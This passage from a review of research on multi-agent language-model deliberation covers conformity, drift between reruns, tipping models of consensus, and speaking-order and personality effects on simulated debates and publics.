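| Environment against economic growth | 5.70 | 5.70 |
| Penalties against voluntary efforts | 2.50 | 1.95 |
| Climate adaptation against energy transition | 5.95 | 6.00 |
| Renewable energy against recycling technology | 1.50 | 1.45 |
| More childcare against a better curriculum | 5.55 | 5.80 |
| Tax benefits against cash for families | 0.05 | 0.05 |
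| Easier housing loans against reserved housing | 5.70 | 5.55 |

The other models behaved similarly. Across all six, agents changed sides in 41 to 50% of seats in debates and 39 to 44% in monologues.

A small study can miss a real difference, so finding none doesn't show that two conditions are equal. Jang and colleagues set a margin of half an agent per room, half the smallest change a single room can show, and checked whether the 90% interval for the average difference fell inside it. It did for five of the six models. For Qwen-3.8-flash the interval ran from 0.16 to 0.68 agents, so hearing the others probably shifted its rooms a little towards the first position.

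An average can also hide effects that push different rooms in opposite directions. To catch these, Jang and colleagues compared each room with itself and subtracted the rerun noise:

excess = |debate − monologue| − |monologue − monologue rerun|

The excess was between 0.2 and 0.6 agents per room, depending on the model, and its 95% interval lay above zero for five of the six models. So hearing the other agents has an effect, but it is usually smaller than one changed vote in a room of six.

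The effect was much larger on environmental means, the choice between penalties and voluntary efforts and the only question that divided GPT-6-sol's personas. The excess there was 1.20 agents per room. A uniform shift from hearing the others can't fully explain this, since the debate and monologue averages differ by only 0.55 and such a shift could add no more than that to the excess. Either the discussions pushed some rooms towards penalties and others away from them, or debates vary more between runs than monologues do. The formula can't separate these explanations because it includes a rerun of the monologue but not of the debate. The 1.20 is a rough figure because it comes from only 20 rooms, but environmental means showed the largest excess in four of the six models, which makes a fluke less likely.

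On five of the seven questions in the table, debates and monologues both finished within half an agent of unanimity. The model leaned so heavily to one side that the other agents could make almost no difference. Rooms that began unanimous on opposite sides also tended to finish close together. The near-match between debates and monologues therefore mostly reflects the model's own strong leaning on lopsided questions. This limits how far the result generalizes, because people usually deliberate about contested questions, and on the only contested one here, hearing the other agents made the most difference.

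The quality of the arguments also did not show whether the agents could hear each other. Jang and colleagues had two language models from other companies score the speeches on standard measures of deliberative quality. The monologues scored 2.15 out of 3 for how well they justified their position, against 1.95 for the debates, and slightly higher on concern for the common good and on respect. The scale is too unreliable for the difference to mean much. Two Korean-speaking team members who scored a sample of the debate speeches by hand barely agreed on justification (kappa of 0.19, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Still, the scores do not suggest that debate produced better reasons.

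It is still unclear why an agent talking to itself changes its mind. Jang and colleagues list several possible causes, including the agent persuading itself by repeatedly generating reasons, and the build-up of text in the prompt. An agent's own earlier words do seem to influence it more than other participants' words. In a separate test based on a real Korean poll, agents were far more likely to switch sides when the prompt presented an opposing argument as their own last statement than when it came from another participant. The instruction may also contribute, because an agent in a monologue is told to continue a discussion that contains only its own speech, and it may take this as a cue to say something new, such as a point for the other side.

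### Conformity in groups with an answer key

Hao and colleagues used a similar control on questions with known answers, so they could check whether the changes were improvements. Five GPT-4o agents at temperature 0 answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark covering subjects from law to physics. They focused their analysis on 1,040 questions on which the five agents disagreed, giving 5,200 agent-question pairs.

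Each agent then answered again under three separate conditions, always starting from its own first answer. Under self-reflection, it saw only that answer and an instruction to reconsider. In the stance-only condition, it also saw the other four agents' answers, and in the full-reasoning condition it saw their explanations as well. The share of answers that changed was 37.0% under self-reflection, 46.9% with the peers' answers and 50.6% with their explanations. Hao and colleagues sorted the pairs by the least information that was enough to produce a change:

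| What happened to the agent's answer | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Changed under self-reflection | 1,923 |
| Held under self-reflection, but moved to a peer's answer after seeing the peers' answers | 960 |
| Held in both of those conditions, but moved to a peer's answer after reading the explanations | 487 |
| Other changes | 143 |
| Never changed | 1,687 |

The second row, which they call strict conformity, makes up 29.3% of the 3,277 pairs that did not change under self-reflection. Of the 2,436 answers that changed when agents saw their peers' answers, 1,342 (55.1%) also changed under self-reflection, though not always to the same option.

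Peers may have played a part even in the 55% of changes that also occurred under self-reflection. Self-reflection changed 37% of all answers, so about 37% of the changes would have overlapped by chance if the two conditions were unrelated. The remaining 18 points show that some answers are unstable and tend to change under either prompt.

The 29.3% figure also has a weakness, because it relies on a single self-reflection call for each pair. An agent that ignored both its peers and its own earlier answer and chose between two options by coin toss would keep its answer under self-reflection half the time. In half of those cases, it would then switch in the stance-only condition. On a question where the group is split between those two options, every switch would match some peer's answer, so this agent would show 50% strict conformity. Real agents are much steadier, since they see their earlier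 answer and often keep it. But because the peers are copies of the same model, an agent that changes its answer by chance often switches to one that a peer already gave. The error can also go the other way, because an agent whose answer happened to change under self-reflection is left out of the count even if its peers would have persuaded it. A second self-reflection call for every pair, like Jang and colleagues' rerun of the monologues, would have shown how large these errors are.

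A further experiment gives much firmer evidence that agents respond to one another. Hao and colleagues took 250 cases in which an agent had begun with a wrong answer and kept it under self-reflection, then showed the agent four made-up peer answers and varied how many were correct. With no correct peer, 5.6% of agents ended up with the right answer. That share rose to 14.0% with one correct peer, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three, an increase that rerun noise could not produce.

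Responding to peers isn't the same as reasoning well. Of the 960 cases of strict conformity, 349 went from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong and 316 from one wrong answer to another. Gains only slightly outnumbered losses, but in about half of the cases where an agent was wrong and steady, no peer had the right answer. After adjusting for how many peers supported the agent's own answer, Hao and colleagues found that agents adopted an available correct answer 33% of the time and abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one about 24% of the time, so peers' answers carry some useful information.

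Peers' explanations added little to this. Among the 487 agents that changed their answers only after reading the explanations, 146 went from wrong to right and 166 from right to wrong. The majority was right on 77.35% of all 4,900 questions both after full reasoning and after self-reflection. The discussion used 57% more tokens to reach that accuracy.

Hao and colleagues also tested the effect of bad explanations. They presented agents with a correct answer as their own earlier answer, then showed them a single peer who favoured a wrong one. They used 500 cases chosen because GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead on them. GPT-4o switched to the wrong answer 64.8% of the time when the peer only asserted that it was right, 78.2% when the peer added vague text that never addressed the question, and 87.0% when the peer gave a plausible but false explanation. The effect of vague text is uncertain, because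 it was only two points in a second version of the experiment that compared vague text with a bare answer, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash was less likely to switch when it read such text. In all three models tested, false explanations tailored to the question drew more agents to the wrong answer than vague text did.

These results come from one round of discussion among identical agents on questions with an answer key. On a policy question, which has no answer key, a researcher can measure how much more agents change their positions when they hear each other, but not whether the changes are improvements. Votes alone don't show whether an agent weighed a good argument or followed the majority.

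### Whether thinking alone is a fair baseline

Subtracting the changes that agents make on their own assumes that those changes are a neutral background. This assumption is hard to accept without checking, for three reasons.

How often a model changes its answer without hearing from peers depends on the prompt. On the same 198 GPQA questions, Hao and colleagues showed GPT-4o one of its own earlier answers. It changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to "reconsider". Two fresh calls with no earlier answer in view disagreed 22.4% of the time. Seeing its earlier answer apparently makes the model stick to it, while the word "reconsider" may suggest that the answer was wrong. Hao and colleagues' main comparison is still reasonable, because all three of their conditions include the instruction to reconsider. But the 37% reflects that instruction as well as the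 second try, so it doesn't measure how unstable an agent would be in a debate where nobody tells it to reconsider.

The background rate of answer changes also differs greatly between models, and can exceed the rate when agents see their peers' answers. On MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers under self-reflection and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. With the peers' answers in view, Qwen3-Plus changed only 47.8%, so simple subtraction would put the peer effect at minus 26 points. Hao and colleagues suggest that the peers' answers narrowed the range of an unstable model's replies. If so, the peers strongly steadied the model. A single number for how much conversation changes agents' answers can't describe both this and GPT-4o's behaviour.

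The third problem is that the right control depends on what the deliberation is meant to show. People also change their minds when they think a question over alone, and few would call that noise. A sealed monologue gives an agent three chances to state its reasons and reread them. If the researcher wants to know what a person would conclude after reflection, some of the movement in a monologue may be part of the effect being studied, and should not be subtracted. If the claim is that citizens learned from one another, the monologue is the right control, because the other agents cannot influence it. In both cases, changes that appear when agents simply answer the same survey question again are noise, since the agents have neither heard nor said anything new.

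This suggests running several controls together. Repeating the vote without any speeches shows how much the vote varies on its own, the sealed monologue shows what an agent's own speeches add, and the full debate shows what the other agents add. Each condition, including the debate, needs at least one identical rerun. Without rerunning the debate, a researcher can't tell whether conversation changes where groups end up or only makes the outcome harder to predict.

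## How small differences grow over rounds of discussion

To test whether conversation makes a verdict less predictable, a researcher can run the same debate many times and check whether the runs drift apart from round to round. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) did this with their five-agent committees in *Chaotic Dynamics in Multi-LLM Deliberation*. That first version, from March 2026, covered only commercial models. They later added experiments on a machine that repeats every run exactly, and changed the title.

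### Measuring the drift between runs

Each committee spent 20 rounds on one of 12 policy scenarios, two each on immigration, health, income, climate, online speech and AI governance. On every turn, an agent wrote an argument of at most 110 words and scored how much it favoured each of the three options, with the scores adding up to 1. The other agents saw these scores. The default window of 15 arguments covered three rounds of discussion.

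Shimao and colleagues studied drift between runs under two conditions. On the repeatable machine, they changed only the wording of the scenario, so any drift came from the wording. With the commercial models, they kept the wording fixed and reran each committee about 20 times at temperature 0, so the drift came from noise between reruns.

In both regimes they measured the drift with a distance curve:

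D(t) = 2 / (R(R − 1)) × Σ_{i<j} ‖p_i(t) − p_j(t)‖

p_i(t) is the average of the five agents' preferences in run i after round t, and the double bars mean the straight-line distance between two such averages. For example, committees with averages of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) are 0.28 apart. D(t) is the average distance over all pairs of runs, and 20 runs make 190 pairs.

If the distance grows by the same percentage every round, the logarithm of D(t) rises in a straight line. Shimao and colleagues fitted a line to rounds 3 to 20 and called its slope λ. Those rounds span 17 steps, so the distance grows by a factor of e^(17λ). For the health coverage scenario, with the commercial models at temperature 0, they found:

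| Committee | Slope λ | Growth from round 3 to 20 | Rounds to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.0221 | 1.5 times | 31 |
| One model, five roles | 0.0541 | 2.5 times | 13 |
| Mixed models, no roles | 0.0947 | 5.0 times | 7 |
| Mixed models, five roles | 0.0519 | 2.4 times | 13 |

The single-model committees used GPT-4.1-mini, and the mixed committees combined models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The roles were a Chair, who had to draw the others' views together, and advocates for welfare, rights, equity and security. Assigning roles and mixing models were each associated with faster drift, but the committee with both drifted only about as fast as the single-model committee with roles. If the two effects had added up, the slope would have been 0.127 and the distance would have grown almost ninefold.

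The evidence for mixing models is stronger than the evidence for roles, because the slopes are noisy. Shimao and colleagues ran one immigration scenario at eight temperatures from 0 to 0.7 and found no trend in the slope when the agents had roles. The eight estimates ranged from 0.040 to 0.097, with a standard deviation of 0.018. Without roles, the standard deviation was 0.010. The slopes of a committee with roles and one without would therefore have to differ by about 0.04 to make chance an unlikely explanation. The difference in the health scenario is 0.032, so it could be due to chance.

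At temperature 0, roles raised the slope in six of the 12 scenarios and lowered it in the other six. The average slope was 0.037 with roles and 0.025 without. All 24 slopes were positive, so some drift is common, but roles clearly speed it up only in particular scenarios. In the immigration scenario, for example, the slope was 0.084 with roles and 0.005 without.

### From drift to different verdicts

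For someone who wants a verdict, growing differences between runs matter only if they change the verdict. In the immigration scenario, the committee chose between a humanitarian rule, a points system and a policy of deterrence. With roles, the decision fragility at temperature 0 was 0.45, meaning that nine of the 20 runs with identical settings ended with a verdict other than the most common one. At temperature 0.7 it was 0.40, so lowering the temperature to 0 did not make the verdict more stable. Without roles, all 20 runs gave the same verdict.

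Some of the variation exists before any discussion. When Shimao and colleagues sent GPT-4.1-mini the same prompt 20 times at temperature 0, the text and the stated preferences varied in 40 to 50% of trials. Measuring how much discussion adds requires a one-shot baseline, in which the same agents vote on the same prompts without hearing one another. The immigration committees without roles come close to this baseline, because in every run at least three of the five agents agreed on an option in round 1. All 20 runs reached the same verdict, so the other 19 rounds probably didn't change the outcome. Committees with roles usually took two or three rounds to form a majority, and 10 to 20% of them never formed a stable one. But five agents with conflicting instructions might also split differently from run to run in a one-shot vote, so the fragility of 0.45 can't be attributed entirely to discussion.

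Two further experiments do point to the discussion. In one, Shimao and colleagues took away one role's instructions at a time in the immigration scenario:

| Role removed | Slope λ | Decision fragility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.084 | 0.45 |
| Chair | 0.030 | 0.00 |
| Equity | 0.041 | 0.25 |
| Welfare | 0.068 | 0.30 |
| Rights | 0.071 | 0.50 |
| Security | 0.082 | 0.45 |

The Chair changed its favourite option an average of 2.8 times per run, while the other four roles each averaged fewer than one change. An agent told to draw everyone's views together follows whichever argument happens to be prominent, and the others then respond to its summary. Removing the Chair made the verdict much steadier, but the median committee then needed 16 rounds to reach a majority instead of two. The slope also fell without a Chair in the four other scenarios tested, though the fall was clearly larger than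 chance only in the health scenario.

The other experiment shortened the agents' memory. Shimao and colleagues cut the window from 15 arguments to three in four scenarios, and the slope fell in all of them. It also fell in both scenarios where they cut the window to one argument. The agents, their roles and the question stayed the same, so the drift depends partly on how many earlier arguments the agents can reread. One of the four scenarios, about releasing AI models, had little drift even with the full window, where the slope was only 0.003. Agents with a short memory still saw the table of preferences, which may be why the drift shrank but did not disappear in every scenario. Shimao and colleagues have not yet tested whether the steadier committees reach better decisions.

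On a machine that gives repeatable results, researchers can follow a single word through a discussion. In their follow-up study, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai replayed a simulated health committee's discussion and made small changes to the model's internal calculation at points where the two highest-scoring tokens were nearly tied. For comparison, they did the same at points where one token was far ahead. The changes altered the text within the next ten tokens in 604 of 5,120 attempts at near-ties (11.8%) and in none of 2,560 attempts at the other points. Changes designed to narrow the gap between the two tokens altered the text 43% of the time, and those designed to widen it did so 2.5% of the time.

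Shimao and Khern-am-nuai let 15 of the altered discussions run to round 20. The text stayed different in all 15, but the preferences or the decision changed in only four, and the final decision in three. Three in 15 is not an estimate of how often a changed word alters the decision, because they picked these cases and their nudges do not imitate the rounding differences that occur on a real server. They also did not compare the committee with a single agent writing a long text on its own, so the experiment does not show that a group magnifies a changed word more than a single agent does.

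### Why a rising curve is not proof of chaos

In the mathematics of chaotic systems such as the weather, the Lyapunov exponent is the long-run rate at which two paths that start almost infinitely close together separate. Shimao and colleagues borrow the name for their slope but describe it as an empirical index of instability. The difference matters because several things could make D(t) rise over 20 rounds in a system that is not chaotic.

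The distance between runs also has an upper limit. Two committees that are each fully certain of a different option are √2, or about 1.41, apart. For 20 runs and three options, the average distance can't exceed 0.99, which occurs when the runs are fully certain and split as evenly as possible. Fivefold growth is therefore possible only if the runs are at most 0.2 apart on average in round 3, and it must eventually stop. A straight line fitted to all 18 rounds averages any early growth with any later plateau, so it shows little about the shape of the curve.

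Shimao and colleagues checked that the upward trend was real by shuffling the order of the rounds 2,000 times in the immigration scenario. The actual slope was far larger than the typical shuffled slope. This test rules out a flat curve, but it does not distinguish exponential growth from committees slowly settling on different verdicts, as one would expect if each committee simply became more confident over time.

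The slope measures how fast differences between runs grow, not how large they are, so it is a poor guide to how much the verdict varies. For a simulated public, fragility is more useful. When Shimao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini six rewordings of the immigration scenario, the slope was 0.030, well below the 0.084 for identical reruns. Yet the committees chose one option under four rewordings and another under two. Rewordings may push committees apart from the start, which leaves less room for growth. With only six runs, the difference between the slopes may also be due to chance.

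The results for the repeatable regime also come from one model with seven billion parameters, which is small even among downloadable models. Near-ties between tokens occur in every model, and Shimao and Khern-am-nuai found the same sensitivity at near-ties in a version with three billion parameters. But neither fact shows how often a much larger model would change its verdict after a rewording. The commercial models are larger, and four of them besides GPT-4.1-mini also drifted in the immigration scenario, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. But their reruns at temperature 0 are not exactly repeatable, so any test of rewording on them includes some rerun noise.

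### A threshold for agreement

Why should a slight difference grow in one committee and fade in another? Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, answers with an equation that physicists use for the way atoms in a magnet line up. Suppose each agent favours option A or option B. Count +1 for A and −1 for B, and let m be the group's average, so that 1 is unanimity for A, −1 is unanimity for B, and four against two is 1/3. In its simplest form, the equation is

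m(t + 1) = tanh[(J × m(t) + h) / T]

J is the strength of the other agents' influence, which grows with each agent's tendency to conform and with the number of others it can see. The model's own bias is h, which is positive towards A and negative towards B. T is the temperature, and tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. An agent picks A with probability (1 + m(t + 1)) / 2.

Take groups of six with J = 1 and a slight lean towards B, h = −0.1. One group starts with four agents for A and the other with three. The table shows the average number of agents for A, which is 3(1 + m):

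| Round | T = 0.5, start 4 | T = 0.5, start 3 | T = 2, start 4 | T = 2, start 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 4.3 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 5.2 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 2.7 |

At the lower temperature, a starting difference of one agent grows to more than five, and the groups end up nearly unanimous on opposite sides. At the higher temperature, the same difference halves every round, and both groups settle at a slight majority for B.

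The slope of tanh explains the contrast. A small gap between two groups is multiplied each round by roughly

(J / T) × (1 − m²)

where m is the new average. When J / T is below 1, this factor is always below 1 and the gap shrinks. When J / T is above 1, the gap grows as long as the groups are near an even split, and it shrinks again once they are close to unanimity. The threshold is J / T = 1. In the example J / T is 2 at the lower temperature and 0.5 at the higher one.

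With a positive J, this equation can't produce chaos, since every group moves steadily in one direction until it stops. Yet the distance between runs with slightly different starting points would grow for several rounds, so the calculated slope would be positive. Shimao and colleagues' curves could come from a process this simple.

The table shows averages, but each agent casts a whole vote, and chance matters a lot in a small group. Suppose there is no lean, J / T is 2, and the six agents start three against three. Each agent's next vote is then a coin toss. The group stays tied 31% of the time, and otherwise one side takes the lead. If the lead is four to two, the next round keeps that majority 89% of the time, ties 9% of the time and reverses it 2% of the time. Most such groups finish nearly unanimous, half of them for A and half for B, so a transcript can end in firm agreement even though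 chance decided the verdict.

If the model leans strongly to one side, the groups become unanimous on that side in almost every run, so the verdict is repeatable because the model is biased. This outcome is Okawa's main concern. Lowering the temperature reduces randomness and locks the group into the shared bias, while raising it weakens the bias.

Okawa tested the idea on ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents acting as financial advisers, each of which proposed a portfolio and revised it over seven rounds. At temperatures below about 0.5, the portfolios converged within a round or two on a heavy concentration in US stocks. Higher temperatures weakened the concentration. In simpler tests, the agents saw only one another's latest choices and chose between the letters O and I, or decided whether Jane or John should take on a task. Okawa could make the models favour one answer by raising that token's score.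 Low temperatures turned even a weak preference into near-unanimity. In groups of 11 the change was gradual, as the equation implies for small groups.

Mixing models weakened the consensus. At a temperature of 1.2, trios of the same model ended with averages between −0.7 and 0.5, depending on the artificial preference, while trios that combined GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek ended between −0.5 and 0.2. This doesn't necessarily contradict the fivefold growth in Shimao and colleagues' mixed committees, because the two studies measure different things. A mixed group may be both less likely to agree unanimously and harder to predict, because its members push it toward different positions.

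Conformity is an incomplete explanation of Okawa's results. When she fitted the equation to each model's votes, DeepSeek agents were pulled most strongly towards the others, but the GPT models had a negative J, so they tended to move slightly away from the group. A group with a negative J cannot cross the threshold, so the shared bias of the GPT agents at low temperatures may instead come from the temperature alone. If J is 0 and h is 0.1, the average is 0.05 at T = 2 and 0.76 at T = 0.1, because each copy of the model picks its favourite answer more reliably at the lower temperature, even without influence from the others. Having each agent deliberate alone at each temperature would show how much of the agreement depends on conversation.

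### Group size

If chance decides which way a small group tips, a larger group should tip more predictably, because the luck of individual votes averages out. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) tests this in groups of two to tens of thousands of agents. It uses the naming game, in which two randomly drawn agents each choose one of two words at the same time. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters, and the game ends when the whole population uses one word.

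Calling a language model for every move would have been far too expensive, so Flint and colleagues first calculated how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible memory. With two words and memories of up to five encounters, there are only 1,365 possibilities. They then simulated the game from these probabilities and checked the simulations against games the models played directly.

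GPT-4o had no initial preference between the words "White" and "African", but its populations drifted towards "African", and more reliably as they grew:

| Agents | Share of runs ending on "African" | Decision fragility |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.599 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.720 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.981 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The same thing happened with four models and 11 pairs of words, although the population size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000. In small populations, a word that gets ahead by luck in the first few rounds soon fills most agents' memories. In large ones, luck has less influence, and the group's choice depends more on how the models habitually respond to their memories. However, large Llama populations often failed to agree on two of the pairs.

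The model's initial preference does not always predict which word the group settles on. Llama on its own preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more agents tended to settle on "gay". Okawa's equation has a fixed lean, so it cannot produce this reversal when the group starts out split according to that lean. The lean has to change with what the agents remember, and a model may respond differently to a mixed history than to an empty one.

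In a simulated deliberation, adding agents can therefore make the verdict more repeatable without making it more representative. If 1,000 copies of one model always reach the same verdict, that may only reflect how the model responds to its own earlier answers. The analogy is loose, however, because citizens in a deliberation earn no points for matching a partner, and Flint and colleagues gave their agents no personas. Larger groups were also more predictable in a version where the agents exchanged short justifications, but Flint and colleagues have not yet established whether reversals occur in that version.

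### Beyond the starting range, and back together

Classical theories of group opinion are based on averaging. In the statistician Morris DeGroot's model, each person moves part of the way towards the views of those they listen to. A later version by Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen also pulls people back towards their own starting views. Under either rule, no one's view can leave the group's starting range. If three people put the chance of rain at 50, 55 and 60%, none of them will ever say 70%.

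Agents in a simulated discussion do. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, had groups of three agents diagnose a disease from a list of symptoms and revise their probabilities over five rounds, with each agent reading one neighbour's answer. In one Llama-3.1-70B group, the probability of COVID rose from 0.60 to 0.93, above every agent's first estimate. To account for this, they added a hidden anchor b, a view towards which the agent keeps moving whatever its neighbour thinks:

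x_i(k + 1) = x_i(k) − α(x_i(k) − x_j(k)) − β(x_i(k) − b_i)

Here x_i is agent i's probability for a given disease, x_j is its neighbour's, α is the strength of the neighbour's pull, and β is the strength of the anchor's pull. Suppose two agents begin at 0.50 and 0.60, with α = 0.3, β = 0.34 (about the average that Pokharel and Dantu estimated) and an anchor of 0.90 for both. After one round, their probabilities are 0.666 and 0.672, which are nearly equal and both above the higher starting value.

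How well this describes real discussions depends on the model. The correct disease's probability rose more than 0.10 above the starting range in 77% of Llama's 30 runs, 23% of Qwen3-32B's and 27% of gpt-oss-20b's. With a threshold of 0.02, the share was about 75% for all three models, but random variation alone could produce that. Three agents make three estimates at the start and 15 afterwards, so if all 18 were independent draws from the same distribution, the highest would come after the start 83% of the time (15/18).

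Pokharel and Dantu also fitted the equation to two runs of each case and used it to predict a third. For Llama, it explained 44% of the round-to-round movement on average, against about 5% for the averaging rules. For Qwen it did no better than the averaging rules, and for gpt-oss it did much worse. The anchor is therefore well supported for one model on ten medical cases. It is also inferred from the agents' answers, and nobody has located it inside the model. Llama's estimates moved the most, and it got the diagnosis right least often, 43% of the time against 57% for the other two.

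If two groups share the same anchor, the anchor equation shrinks the gap between their averages by the fraction β every round, the reverse of Okawa's tipping. At β = 0.34, an eighth of the gap remains after five rounds. A group can therefore move far from its members' starting views and still end in nearly the same place on every run. Plain averaging in a ring, where each agent listens to one neighbour and has one listener, leaves the group's average unchanged, so any gap between two runs' averages persists even as the agents within each run come to agree.

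Conversations between copies of one model can also grow more alike in style. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had seven models debate 20 controversial topics in pairs. When a model debated itself, the conversations moved towards a stable pattern that depended on the model rather than the topic. They measured the content and style of the conversations as well as the stances, so two conversations could develop the same habits and still reach opposite verdicts.

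Whether discussion widens or narrows the differences between runs seems to depend mostly on how close the model is to an even split on the question. A strong lean or anchor would explain why Jang and colleagues' rooms tended to finish close together even from opposite starts. In the same study, hearing the others mattered most on the one question that divided the simulated Koreans. Before trusting a verdict, a researcher can check which case applies by starting some rooms unanimous for each option and measuring whether the gap between them closes. If it closes, reruns will probably agree, and the verdict will mostly reflect the model's own lean. If it stays open or widens, the starting votes and chance in the early rounds decide the outcome, so a researcher can learn very little from a single run.

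## Speaking order, persona prompts and the choice of model

If chance in the early rounds can decide a verdict, so can any choice that shapes those rounds, such as who speaks first, how each agent is described and which model plays them all. Researchers usually test these choices by changing one and keeping the others fixed.

### Who speaks first

*When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) tested speaking order with groups of three agents, two running a weaker model and one a stronger model. Each group answered 798 multiple-choice questions with known answers, drawn from four benchmarks. The agents spoke in turn for four rounds at temperature 0, and the majority of their final answers became the group's answer. The study combined seven models into ten weak-strong pairings and ran each pairing once with the stronger agent speaking first and once with it speaking last.

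To measure influence, Xu and colleagues also put every question to each model alone. On about 45% of the questions, the weak and strong models gave different answers when alone and the group chose one of the two. In these cases, the group chose the strong model's answer 79.8% of the time when that model spoke first and 58.8% when it spoke last. The groups got 68.8% of all questions right with the strong model first and 66.4% with it last. Alone, the strong models averaged 62.3% and the weak ones 41.3%.

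For a simulated public, the gap in influence matters more than the gap in accuracy. With a 21-point gap on 45% of the questions, reversing the order switched the group's answer from one side to the other on a net total of about 9% of all questions. Accuracy changed by only 2.3 points because the strong side was sometimes wrong and the weak side sometimes right. A policy question has no answer key, and each switch would produce a different verdict.

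This is probably because only the first statement of a debate is independent. When the strong agent speaks last, it reads statements by two copies of one model, and the second copy has already read the first. Their agreement looks like agreement between two people, but it is weaker evidence. The strong agent never speaks between the two weak ones, so the experiment can't separate the advantage of speaking first from the disadvantage of facing two agents who agree.

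The order effect was also smaller when the models differed more in ability. It was 21 points at the average gap and shrank by about 0.4 points for each extra point of difference in the models' accuracy when working alone. On this trend, the effect would be about 25 points for models 10 points apart and about 16 for models 35 points apart. Most simulated publics use one model for every seat, so the trend suggests a large effect there, but the study tested no pairing that equal.

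In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues had a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral agent debate for ten rounds, plus opening and closing statements, in all six possible speaking orders. A second model scored each statement from 1 (strong disagreement) to 7 (strong agreement). Speaking order had a statistically significant effect on average attitudes in the debates on abortion, climate change and gun violence. In the opening statements and first rounds, all three agents leaned further right when the Republican spoke first and further left when the Democrat did. Bandaru and colleagues report that by the closing statements, attitudes tended to be the same whether a partisan or the neutral agent had opened. They give no figures, so it's hard to tell how close the closing positions were.

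Several differences from the multiple-choice debates could explain the result. These debates ran for ten rounds instead of four, and the agents' personas committed them to a party. The agents also didn't have to vote, so a group could not settle early on one answer. The multiple-choice groups behaved as if an early lead locked in, as in the tipping equation, while the partisan agents behaved as if each returned to a fixed view, as in the anchor equation.

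### Later statements can also weigh more

In *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had ten agents answer a question separately, after which each agent read all ten answers and revised its own. The researchers kept the answers the same, changed only their order in the prompt, and found that later positions carry more weight. This does not contradict the first-speaker advantage, because they did not change who spoke first.

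Putting the correct answers last raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 70.4% to 81.8% on a logic task and from 64.8% to 76.0% on a geometric shapes task. GPT-4o-mini gained three to four points on the same tasks. This shows that position affects accuracy even when the content is identical, though it can't be used as a method because it requires knowing the correct answers. In a larger test, Zhang and colleagues started with 40 agents on one side and added opponents after them. Twenty opponents were enough for a 50% change in the outcome.

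When a model reads finished statements, the last ones are closest to the point where it starts writing and seem to get more weight. When agents speak in turn, the order also determines what each has read before it writes, so early statements can shape later ones. A debate in turns has both effects, and the 21 points that Xu and colleagues measured are what remains after subtracting any advantage of the last speaker. A researcher could separate the two effects by shuffling each round's finished statements before the next round begins, and comparing the result with that of changing who speaks first.

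Zhang and colleagues also found that grouping similar views together led to more agreement than a random order did, whether the correct views came first or last. A simulated panel may therefore look more united if its three supporters of penalties speak one after another than if they are mixed in with the other speakers.

Whether speaking late helps also depends on the task. *AI Tour Meeting* (2026) had agents plan a group trip by making proposals and voting on them. Each of 50 meetings ran three times at each level of conflict, with the participants rotating through the three speaking positions. When the participants' preferences were aligned, position made no significant difference. When their preferences conflicted, the second and third speakers' proposals were accepted significantly more often than the first speaker's, probably because later speakers had seen the earlier proposals and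 votes and could adapt. Most of the first speaker's successful proposals came after it had asked the others what they wanted.

Speaking first may therefore help an agent get its own answer adopted, and speaking later may help it put together a compromise. Jang and colleagues randomize the order in each round, which prevents any agent from holding the better position throughout. The order still affects each single run, but as noise rather than a systematic bias, so averaging over many rooms reduces the effect.

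### Personality prompts

The order effect is about as large as the effect of a few lines on an agent's temperament. Xu and colleagues added prompts that set one of the "Big Five" personality traits, a standard scheme in psychology, to high or low. They tested agreeableness and extraversion, always with the strong agent speaking last. Against the same groups without personality prompts, the results for agreeableness were:

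| Prompt | Change in the strong agent's influence (points) | Change in group accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent less agreeable | +9.6 | +1.6 |
| Strong agent more agreeable | −11.1 | −5.1 |
| Weak agents less agreeable | −4.8 | −2.4 |
| Weak agents more agreeable | +3.8 | 0.0 |

Whichever side was less agreeable gained influence. The strong agent's influence was almost 21 points higher when it was prompted to be less agreeable than when it was prompted to be more agreeable, the same as the difference between speaking first and last. The prompts barely affected how well the models did alone, so the change came from how they handled disagreement. Giving the better model more influence did not always make the group more accurate. With a stubborn strong agent and two accommodating weak ones, the strong side's influence reached 71.4%, but accuracy was 67.2%, compared with 68.1% when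 only the strong agent had a prompt.

These prompts explicitly told agents how to behave, so it isn't surprising that the agents complied. A shorter version without those instructions gave broadly the same pattern, but Xu and colleagues tried it on only one pair of models.

The results for extraversion may come from the personality template itself and not the trait, because the side with the prompt lost influence whether the trait was set to high or low. The strong agent lost 3.0 points of influence when it was made more extraverted and 4.1 when it was made less extraverted. When the weak agents had the prompts, the weak side lost 3.9 points either way. The comparison groups had no template. Agents with the same template and every trait set to neutral would have been a better control. This objection is much weaker for agreeableness, where the high and low settings had opposite effects.

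### The persona of whoever decides

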